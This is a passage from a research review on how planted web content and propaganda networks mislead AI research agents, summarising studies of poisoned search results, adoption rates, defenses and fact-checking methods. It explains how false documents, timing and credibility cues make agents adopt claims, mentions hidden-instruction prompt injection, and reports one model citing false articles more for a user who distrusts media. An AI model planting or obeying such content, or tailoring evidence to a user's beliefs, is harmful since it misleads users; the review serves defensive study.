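PoisonedRAG, an earlier laboratory study, showed that a few false texts can make a system give an attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. But in that experiment, the attackers could add documents directly to the collection the system searched. The newer studies show how an outsider could get the same kind of material in front of an agent through an ordinary account on a public site.

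### Campaigns by governments and parties

The best-documented campaigns are Russian. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and sells reliability ratings of news sites, asked ten chatbots about stories from a network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, created the network. The chatbots repeated its false stories in about a third of their answers.

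Another network, called Pravda, republishes pro-Kremlin material on some 150 sites in dozens of languages. Few people read it. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network might be aimed at AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming". NewsGuard soon reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later in 2025, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their test of four chatbots, about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the Pravda network's sites. They attributed this to data voids, because the chatbots referred to those sites mostly when better sources had published little on the question.

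If the network has groomed the models themselves, they should repeat its claims even when good reporting is easy to find. But if data voids are the cause, the problem should shrink as reporters and fact-checkers fill them. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* offers some support for the data-void explanation. It says that later attempts to replicate an audit get different results partly because chatbots begin to cite new reporting and debunks.

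That also helps explain the high rates in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that ten AI tools repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. NewsGuard tests claims in the month when they are spreading, which is when reliable sources on them are scarcest. Some of its questions assume the false claim is true, and others imitate a person who wants to spread it. The figures are useful as a worst case, but an ordinary user asking an ordinary question should see false claims less often.

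A newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had a more encouraging result. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025 and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

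The AI systems mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines listed them. So the planted pages were reaching the chatbots, which usually recognized them. But Claude's failed answers cited such sites more often than its successful ones did, and Meta AI attributed one false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video made to look like the magazine's work.

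Google objected that the test questions were rare and did not represent normal use. They probably are rare, but rare questions are where data voids occur. The NPR article also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate AI answers on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers if they enter its training data. False pages can presumably influence a model in the same way, so grooming remains possible even if it doesn't explain the results so far.

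Domestic campaigns can use the same gaps. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard collected 168 answers about US election races from seven chatbots before the November midterms. NewsGuard found that 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Local races suit these sites because few real reporters may be covering those races.

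This figure measures something different from the tests on Russian stories. A partisan site can publish accurate facts and leave out the inconvenient ones, so 48.2 percent is not an error rate. The harm is that readers can't see whose account they are getting. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes an article in which the researchers describe this as "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". NewsGuard has a commercial interest here too, since it sells labels for this purpose.

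The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to newspapers than to private individuals. This is usually sensible, but it also lets a fake newspaper gain credibility with little effort. Lookalike sites can hurt real newspapers too. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations of them.

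### False claims and hidden instructions

In all these cases, the planted text was a claim that an agent might believe. A page can also contain instructions for the agent, such as an order to recommend a certain shop, written in white on a white background. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Many developers now screen web pages for it, but that screening does little against false claims.

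Filters for hidden instructions check for commands addressed to an AI system, invisible text or strange strings of characters. A false comment recommending Sol Azteca for Mexican food in Austin contains none of these and reads like honest comments about real restaurants. An agent can tell it is false only by checking it against facts about Austin.

An agent can also guard against hidden instructions with a simple rule, though models don't follow it perfectly: never obey instructions found on a web page. No such rule exists for claims, because a research agent reads pages to learn what they claim and would have nothing to report if it believed none of them.

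Zhang and colleagues tried another kind of filter, which uses the same statistics as some machine-text detectors but flags surprising wording instead of predictable wording. Such filters can catch older attacks that used garbled strings of words. The team used three methods to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. Given one snippet of each kind, the methods would pick out the planted one only 62 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The planted text was also more predictable than what people normally write on forums, so a filter that removed odd wording would have thrown out real comments and kept the planted ones.

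Planted items were no easier to detect in the finished report. Reports with a planted item were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. This comparison slightly overstates how well the attack hides, because two reports on the same question will be similar anyway. But the planted item usually changed only a sentence or two, which left little for a filter to detect.

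### Signs of planting

An agent can look for signs outside the text. Liu and colleagues list several that their paid posts displayed, but warn that none proves intent. Nobody has measured how often these signs are wrong. Honest new sites and new authors will often show them too.

| Sign | What the $14 purchase looked like | Who else would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A very new page on a site where anyone can post | Doubao cited a post about an hour after it went up | A programmer who posts the first warning about a software bug |
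| Nearly the same text on several sites | 13 posts on five sites | A new charity that puts its appeal everywhere it has an account |
| Posts that appear almost together | All 13 within 28 minutes | A start-up that announces its first product at a set time |
| An account that suddenly changes subject | Accounts with a history of posts about unrelated businesses | A food blogger who starts writing about her cancer treatment |

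Another sign is that nothing on the subject is older than the posts. This was true of PedoSAT, but a newly opened clinic would also have no older material about it.

Even a fairly good sign of planting will mostly flag honest pages if planting is rare, as with machine-text detectors. If 2 percent of new pages on a subject are planted, and the sign appears on 80 percent of planted pages and 10 percent of honest ones, only about 14 percent of the pages with the sign are planted. If half the pages are planted, which is conceivable for reviews of diet pills, the figure is about 89 percent.

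Finding several signs of planting at once adds less evidence than it seems to, because the signs tend to occur together. For example, residents of a flooded town might set up a website listing the streets with safe water, then paste the same list into three neighborhood forums within ten minutes. The site would show nearly every sign of planting, since it is a day old and nobody links to it, but it might still be the best source available.

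An agent relying on these signs would also miss the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated. A years-old Reddit thread full of honest advice may have one false comment near the bottom. The agent would have to examine that comment separately, checking when it was posted and whether anyone else mentions the same restaurant. If nobody does, the restaurant may be invented or new.

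## How do today's agents judge what they retrieve?

A planted page misleads a research agent only if it reaches the agent and the agent then believes it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, separate these two steps:

> adoption rate = share of runs in which the page reaches the agent × share of those runs in which the agent adopts the claim

The adoption rate is the share of an agent's answers that endorse a planted false claim as their own conclusion. Answers that only mention or refute the claim don't count. Researchers can study the second step almost on its own by putting the page containing the claim into the search results themselves.

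### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, invented four worlds so that models couldn't answer from memory. The worlds contain 77 websites with 15,476 linked articles about made-up laws, companies and events. About 43 percent of the sites are unreliable by design. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587 questions.

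The agent was prompted to be skeptical and compare sources, and it could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Six models answered every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times under the same conditions except for one false article at the top of the first search.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with the false article first | Net loss of correct answers |
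| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

One question was about the maximum penalty for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that doesn't exist, and said the lower figure was a common mistake based on an earlier draft of the law. An agent that believed this had a reason to discount the correct articles. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including correct ones, and still gave the false figure.

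Conflicting sources should prompt an agent to search more, but GPT-5 made 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a user could not have told from the stated confidence that more of the answers were wrong.

People who used the same search tool on 50 questions from one world scored 98 percent with ordinary results and 93 percent with the false article. They saw each question once in each condition and, unlike the agents, may have remembered some answers from their first attempt. But even if memory had made every second attempt perfect, they would still have scored about 86 percent on first attempts with the false article. The sample is small, but it shows that people could answer the questions from the articles.

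GPT-5 also got about a third of the questions wrong when there was no planted article at the top. Agents can make mistakes even when the pages they read are accurate. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes search agents that find true evidence about a similar question and give the answer to that question instead of the one they were asked.

### False documents in long research tasks

The models in the Synthetic Web test date from 2025 or earlier, and they gave short answers. Zhu and colleagues used newer models and a task closer to what research agents do. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, then generated a total of 5,933 documents to support these conclusions. For a task about simulating catalysts in an electric field, the false conclusion was that the chemistry program Gaussian had a new keyword that solved the problem, and that 92 percent of research groups in the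 field already used it.

The researchers inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. Each agent ran on three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Without the documents, no report reached any of the false conclusions. With one document, the average adoption rate was 54.7 percent. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0 percent with three and 58.3 percent with five.

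Some of these falsehoods are harder to catch than the $8.7 million penalty because there may be no page that contradicts them. People rarely write articles to say that a keyword doesn't exist, so an agent would have to check the program's manual and notice that the keyword is missing.

On Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker looked safer than DeerFlow mainly because its searches missed the documents more often. WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 55 percent of reports and DeerFlow in 76 percent, but WebThinker retrieved the documents in only 72 percent of runs, against 94 percent for DeerFlow. When they did retrieve the documents, WebThinker adopted the conclusion 76 percent of the time and DeerFlow 81 percent. Across all six combinations of agent and model, the adoption rate after retrieval ranged from 51 to 81 percent.

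Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. The table shows how adoption changed when they varied one feature of the documents at a time.

| What changed | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a prestigious institution to an obscure one | 61.0% → 46.2% | 54% → 8% |
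| From a research paper to a social media post | 61.0% → 37.5% | 54% → 28% |
| From one document to three | 54.7% → 61.0% | 27% → 54% |

The open-source agents were influenced more by whether a document looked like a paper than by the institution it named, while Gemini was influenced more by the institution. Gemini also responded to extra documents much more than the others did, which is closer to the repetition effects Schuster and colleagues found in small models. But an agent may have reason to trust files from its user more than pages from the web, so Gemini's figures might be different for pages it found itself.

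Both cues are easy to fake, as the bixonimania hoax showed. One of the institutions in this experiment, the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center", was invented. Part of the style effect may come from length, since the posts stated the claims in a few lines while the papers had room for methods and data. Blogs (53.0 percent) did better than news articles (44.0 percent), so the agents weren't simply following the usual ranking of publishers.

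### Does it matter where the false page ranks?

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents rely too much on the top result, which they call "positional anchoring". Their experiment couldn't test this because it compared a false article in first place with no added article. The drop from 65.1 to 18.2 percent could come from the article's rank or just from its presence.

Zhu and colleagues varied the rank of the false documents, putting them at the front of the search results, where their relevance placed them, or at the back. Average adoption was 66.2, 65.5 and 64.5 percent, respectively. With about 600 reports in each condition, differences this small could easily be chance. Most of the damage in the Synthetic Web test therefore probably came from the false article's presence rather than its rank, and agents might have done nearly as badly if it had ranked fifth.

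Rank could still matter in other settings. Zhu and colleagues wrote each snippet to state or imply the false conclusion, so an agent could pick up the claim without opening the page. If the false claim appears only in the full text, a low-ranked page may do less harm because the agent never opens it. On the real web, rank also determines whether a page appears in the first ten results. Moving the false article down the list in the Synthetic Web test would show how much of its effect depends on position.

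Timing made a much larger difference than rank. Agents adopted an average of 40.5 percent of the falsehoods when the documents appeared in their first search and 44.2 percent when the documents could appear only in later searches. They adopted 85.5 percent when the documents appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report, even though the researchers put them at the bottom of that search's results. An agent that finds a false claim early may still find better evidence or drop the claim as it condenses its notes. WebThinker, which condenses its notes more heavily than DeerFlow, adopted 27.7 percent of the early falsehoods but 87.7 percent of the late ones. Its resistance to the early falsehoods seems to have come from its later research, not from skill at recognizing false documents.

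Someone who plants a page usually can't choose when an agent finds it. But an agent's last searches often fill gaps in a nearly finished report, and those gaps are likely to be data voids.

### Do models use what they know?

Zhu and colleagues used a document only if five models with web search had all checked it and judged it false. Those five included the three models that later ran the agents, yet the agents adopted the documents' conclusions in 50 to 76 percent of reports. This shows that an agent can accept a document that its own model would reject if asked to check it. The result doesn't measure how well the models check documents, because the researchers rewrote or discarded any document that the five models did not all judge false.

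Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied the same gap with statistics. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, sometimes backed an estimate with statistics that couldn't be right. In one version, the analyst put retention at 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.97 to 49.03, based on 2,400 customers. The margin of error for a sample of that size is

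> 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2400) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points either way. The analyst's interval allowed 0.03 points.

The researchers measured how far the analyst pulled the model's estimate away from the other sources:

> source preference = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model ignored the analyst, and 1 means it ignored the other sources. In the retention example, the other sources averaged about 82 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval seemed "unrealistically precise", then estimated 52 to 55 percent, which gives a score of 0.82 to 0.91.

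When the analyst stood alone, valid statistics swayed the models more than a description of the method with no statistics. Impossible statistics had about 74 percent of that extra effect across all models and subjects. Technical jargon that didn't fit the task had almost no effect, so the models did pay some attention to content, but they were much better at noticing whether the method sounded right than at checking whether the numbers were possible.

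The average hides large differences between subjects. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the total influence on the model's estimate, which would be 25 percent if all four sources counted equally.

| Subject | Flaw identified when shown alone | Method, no statistics | Method, valid statistics | Method, impossible statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
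| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Return on advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

On customer retention, the impossible interval gave the analyst no more influence than offering no statistics. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved almost the same way. Pradhan and Goley say that a rational agent should find impossible statistics no more credible than none, and these models roughly met that standard on this subject. A stricter standard would require agents to put less trust in everything else the analyst reports, because an impossible number suggests that the analyst was careless or made it up.

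The advertising flaw is so technical that Opus rarely identified it even when asked to review the claim in isolation. When Opus credited the analyst there, the problem was more a lack of knowledge than a failure to apply it. Disease prevalence is the clearest case of a model failing to apply its knowledge. Opus nearly always identified that flaw in isolation, yet it gave the impossible statistic more weight than the valid one.

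However, the isolation test overstates how well the models judge sources. The models were asked for a statistical review, and every model also found something to criticize in every valid claim. Objecting to every claim catches all the real errors but is little help in deciding which source to believe.

### Do warnings and extra checks help?

Warnings have the same weakness. Pradhan and Goley tried three. Telling the models to think critically about all sources did almost nothing. They also tried asking the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and giving them a checklist of the exact flaws to look for.

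| Model and instruction | Source preference, impossible statistics | Source preference, valid statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, no warning | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Opus 4.5, check consistency | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Opus 4.5, checklist | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4, no warning | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4, check consistency | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, checklist | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result "blanket skepticism" because the models that lost trust in impossible statistics lost trust in valid ones too. That label seems too harsh for these two models. Simply asking Opus to check for consistency cut its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05. The instructions helped weaker models less. Given a checklist of the exact flaws, the open model Qwen 32B relied more on both kinds of statistics. Such a checklist is also unrealistic, because whoever writes it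 has to know the flaws in advance.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses on DeerFlow. One was a prompt that told the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it. The other was a second agent, running on the same model, that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it.

| Defense | Adoption rate across the three models |
| --- | --- |
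| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The combination worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, it left adoption at 62 percent, slightly worse than either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same collection of pages as the original agent, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation. This would happen on the real web too, so a checker needs to search sources that the first agent didn't.

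These tests counted only false conclusions, so they don't show how many true ones the defenses removed. An agent could reach an adoption rate of zero by refusing to conclude anything.

Checking also helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, had ten agents shop for products in a collection of 72,039 real web pages with fake brands planted among them. They recorded whether an agent took up a fake brand, looked for independent evidence about it, and dropped it before recommending a product. A prompt urging caution led agents to check more often, but agents that had already taken up a fake brand rarely dropped it as a result.

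Bi and colleagues also presented each false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion in a personal post, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and on a page with ratings, certificates and user feedback. The agents got worse at recognizing the false evidence as its apparent support grew. They were less likely to recommend a fake brand when they searched over several rounds than when they were given all the pages at once, but they were no better at spotting what was wrong with the evidence. Perhaps they came across enough real brands to fill their lists.

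### How well do models rate websites?

An agent could avoid some errors by not trusting unreliable sites. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of 2,286 English-language news sites with NewsGuard's. The models classified each site as reliable or unreliable from the text of its homepage. They flagged 85 to 97 percent of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rejected 32 percent of the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35 percent.

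Suppose a model flags 90 percent of unreliable sites and 35 percent of reliable ones, making it only about 2.6 times as likely to flag an unreliable site as a reliable one. If one in ten sites in an agent's results is unreliable, about 78 percent of the sites it flags will be reliable. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones, so an agent that filtered sources this way would skew its evidence on political questions.

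The models did nearly as well when they saw only a site's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. They were probably relying largely on what they had learned about well-known outlets in training. That is a sensible way to judge the BBC, but it can't help with a site that launched last week, and most of the domains that AI search engines cited in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit appeared only once.

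Loru and colleagues also asked 50 people without special expertise to rate Italian news sites by reading the homepage and up to two articles. Their ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. By contrast, people in the Synthetic Web test got 93 percent of their answers right despite the false article. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that people in the Synthetic Web test could compare several articles about the same fact, while the raters had to judge a site mostly by its own pages.

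Researchers can also use ratings to assess the sites an AI system cites. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims from fact-checkers' files, phrasing each claim in six ways. Half the phrasings presented the user as checking the claim, and half as believing it. The researchers looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a directory that rates news outlets, and left out sites with no rating.

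| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Answers citing a disinformation site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

GPT-5 cited a slightly lower share of non-credible sources than GPT-4o, but it cited so many pages that about one in seven of its answers linked to a disinformation site. Such a link isn't always a mistake, since an answer may cite a false story to debunk it. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because every claim had already been fact-checked, whereas an agent in a data void has no fact-check to find. Between 16 and 35 percent of the assistants' citations went to fact-checking sites.

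The user's wording made little difference. For GPT-4o, 2.7 percent of rated sources were non-credible when the user believed the claim and 1.8 percent when the user was checking it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 cited a higher share of credible sources when it used its slower "thinking" mode (85.8 percent against 69.8 percent). But it switched to that mode automatically, and in only 58 of 600 conversations, so differences in the questions may explain the result.

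An agent might not use site ratings well even if they were perfect. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a source's wrong answer and being told how often that source was right. When the stated accuracy rose from 20 to 90 percent, a Gemma model went from following the wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time to 58.6 percent, and a Claude model went from 2.6 to 20.3 percent. A Qwen model barely reacted, going from 27.3 to 25.9 percent. Following a source that is usually right is often reasonable, so the Gemma figure isn't necessarily a fault, but a rating is useless if the model ignores it, as the Qwen model did.

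### What do newer models do?

The worst failures come from the oldest models. Shah and Ozgur tested no model newer than GPT-5, and the newest model Pradhan and Goley tested was GPT-5.4. Most of the evidence on rating and choosing websites comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Tests of models released since mid-2026 are fewer and cover narrower questions.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5) in October. The models answered five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, a search tool returned the same ten articles, one of which contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory.

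The OpenAI models never cited the false articles. They cited about three of the ten results per answer, so random choice would have led them to cite the false one in about 30 percent of answers. The Claude models cited six or seven results per answer, so random choice would have produced a rate of 60 to 70 percent. Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 24 percent of its answers, Sonnet 5.5 in 26 percent and Fable 5.1 in 6 percent. These models can evidently distinguish a bad article from a good one, at least on a heavily reported subject where the other nine results are sound. These figures are citation rates, so they can't be compared with the adoption rates of Zhu and colleagues.

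Hagar mainly studied the effect of what the agent remembers about its user. In some runs, the model was also given a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 27 of 50 answers (54 percent) with this note, compared with 12 of 50 (24 percent) without it. No other model showed a clear increase. A simpler note, that the user liked reading a particular publisher, made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A person's reading habits are not evidence of which article is accurate, and an agent that lets them shape its choice of sources may give two users different evidence for the same question.

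Another recent experiment suggests that a new model may accept a baseless claim when it has nothing to check the claim against. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of a made-up item and let it abstain if it had too little evidence. In one setup, the only evidence was a stored record that contained a code. Opus 5 gave that code in 25 of 36 trials and abstained in the other 11. When the record was labeled as unchecked, Opus 5 still gave the code in 18 of 36. A research agent can face the same situation when it reads its own notes or a subagent's summary with no sign of where a claim came from.

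The model behaved very differently when Bronder gave it a tool that could look up the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time, including the 96 in which the planted code was wrong. Bronder ran this test separately and changed some of the instructions, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. The check was also unusually easy, because a single call always returned the correct code. On the web, an agent has to work out for itself where to find a reliable check.

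## What can agents learn from open-source investigators and fact-checkers?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is investigation using publicly available material, such as satellite images, court records and social media posts. Military analysts, reporters and human rights investigators practice it, and they often know as little about who posted a video as a research agent knows about who wrote a web page. Fact-checkers at news organizations do similar work. An agent can easily copy some of their methods, but others depend on tools or contacts that it may not have.

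### One video, from claim to finding

In July 2018 a video of soldiers shooting two women and two young children on a dirt road spread on social media. People said it came from Cameroon, whose government called it fake news. BBC Africa Eye, an investigative team, worked out where and when it was filmed, with help from Amnesty International, the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, and volunteers on Twitter. The BBC published the result as *Anatomy of a Killing* (2018).

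The video begins with a mountain ridge in the background. The team spent hours comparing the ridge with the terrain of northern Cameroon, until a Cameroonian source suggested looking near the town of Zelevet. The ridge matched the terrain there, and the road, trees and buildings matched satellite images.

Older satellite images showed when some of those buildings had gone up or come down, which put the killings between late 2014 and early 2016. A footpath in the video appears only in the dry season, in the first months of the year. The team then used the soldiers as sundials:

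> height of the sun above the horizon = arctan(height of the soldier / length of his shadow)

If a man 1.8 meters tall casts a one-meter shadow, the sun is about 61 degrees above the horizon. The shadow also shows the sun's direction. At a known place, the sun reaches a given height in a given direction on only two sets of dates a year, one on each side of midsummer. The team arrived at a date between March 20 and April 5, 2015. The sun follows the same path in September, but that is outside the dry season.

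The government had also said that its soldiers in the area carried different weapons and wore different uniforms. The team identified one rifle as a Zastava M21, a Serbian model that some Cameroonian units use, and found Facebook photos of soldiers in the area wearing similar uniforms. The government announced in August 2018 that it had arrested seven soldiers, and in 2020 a military court convicted five.

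The team established where and when the video was filmed by comparing it with things its maker didn't control, such as the shape of a mountain and the position of the sun, so they didn't have to trust whoever posted it. An agent with terrain data and a good image model might match the ridge faster than people could, and the shadow calculation is quick. But an agent that receives only a page's extracted text can't see the ridge, and it has no source in Cameroon to send it a tip.

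### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts often have to pass reports to people who can't examine the source. The British Admiralty developed a two-part grade for this during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. A letter rates the source's reliability, based mainly on its record, and a number rates the report's credibility, given everything else the analyst knows.

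| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The Casio watch shows why an analyst should grade the source and the claim separately. The BBC's claim that the watch came out in 1991 would get a B5, because a usually reliable broadcaster gave a date that primary sources contradict. If an unknown collector posted the correct year, 1989, and independent documents confirmed it, that post would get an F1. A single "quality" score could easily rank the BBC's date higher, which is roughly what happened on Wikipedia. With two grades, an agent would use the collector's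 date, keep trusting the BBC about other things, and stay undecided about the collector's next claim.

But analysts have trouble keeping the two grades separate. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. Only about a quarter treated the scales as independent. The rest expected a B source to produce a 2, a C source a 3, and so on. In an earlier field exercise that Samet describes, 87 percent of ratings were matching pairs of this kind and 74 percent were B2, so readers could learn very little from them.

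Some connection between the grades is reasonable, because if an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. The connection becomes a problem when the analyst gets other evidence but still bases the number on the letter alone.

The officers also disagreed about what the grades mean. Their estimates of the chance that a "possibly true" report is true ranged from 40 to 80 percent, a sixfold difference in odds. They agreed much more on the order of the grades. On average, they gave a report from an unreliable source about a 75 percent chance of being true if other sources had confirmed it, but gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source less than a 40 percent chance. The number, which grades the report, therefore affected their estimates more than the letter, which grades the source. Mandel and colleagues did not find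 this imbalance in 2023, so it may depend on the task.

Of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, Samet excluded 12 for giving incoherent answers, so these results probably make the scale look better than it is. More instructions may not help. In another study by Baker and Mace, officers' credibility ratings differed from the instructors' answers about half the time, and a flow diagram that led them through the rating step by step did not improve the match.

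Samet recommended replacing both grades with a single probability based on all the evidence. That makes sense for the conclusion a user reads, but an agent should also keep the grades in its notes to help it decide what to check next. It should check whether the source really made the claim if the grade is B5, and find out who the source is if the grade is F2.

An agent would have to give many websites an F, since it has no record to judge them by. It should also be strict about awarding a 1. Samet asked what that grade would mean if a few sources confirmed one another by repeating the same improbable item. Five copies of one press release should not earn a 1.

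### Leaving the page

To grade a source, an agent first has to find out who is behind it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people do this on live websites: 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers, and 25 Stanford undergraduates.

In one task, historians and fact-checkers compared the websites of two medical organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians judged the sites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and a number of them decided the College was more reputable, but the fact-checkers did not.

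The fact-checkers used what is now called lateral reading. They skimmed a page, then opened other sites in new tabs and judged the page by what those sources said about it and its publisher. The historians and students mostly read "vertically", staying on the site and studying its own description of itself. The fact-checkers were also quick to find out who had paid for a California lawsuit, another task described in The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*. They showed more "click restraint" too, choosing carefully among search results before opening one.

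MiddleWeb suggests that the historians' expertise worked against them. Historians are used to trusting footnotes because editors and reviewers vouch for them in scholarly publishing, but nobody has to check the footnotes on a website. The open-source agents that Zhu and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. They believed false claims more often when the claims were presented as a research paper than as a social media post.

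Leaving a page to check it elsewhere isn't enough if the search is poor. Stanford News (2017) reports that even the historians and students who read laterally often searched badly, for example by leaving out quotation marks around an exact phrase. The study also can't show that lateral reading caused the fact-checkers' success, because there were only ten of them and they may have known more about advocacy groups to begin with.

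Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy, turned these habits into a routine called SIFT:

1. **Stop.** Before reading on, ask whether you know the site and what you need from it.
2. **Investigate the source.** Find out who publishes it and what others say about them.
3. **Find better coverage.** Look for a more trustworthy account of the same claim.
4. **Trace** claims, quotes and images back to their original context.

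Caulfield designed the first step partly for people who share posts in anger, but agents need it too. The shopping agents in the study by Bi and colleagues rarely dropped a fake brand once they had adopted it, so an agent should investigate a source before adding its claims to its notes. The third step often saves the most work, because an agent that finds a better account can ignore the doubtful page. In a data void, though, there may be no better account, and searching can do harm. In one study, people who searched the web to check false news articles became more likely to believe them, particularly when their searches returned low-quality pages (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, cited in *From Questions to Trust Reports*, 2026).

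### Systems that read laterally

*Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Dake Zhang, 2026) describes several systems built to do this work for human readers. The first, ReadProbe, used a language model to write questions about a page, then searched the web and answered the questions with citations. It led to two public competitions at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs.

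The 2024 competition separately tested how well systems could ask good questions about a news article and find documents that answer them. The systems were fairly good at finding documents, but asking good questions was harder, even for the best language models of the time. The models' questions were less varied than the questions human experts wrote and had little overlap with them.

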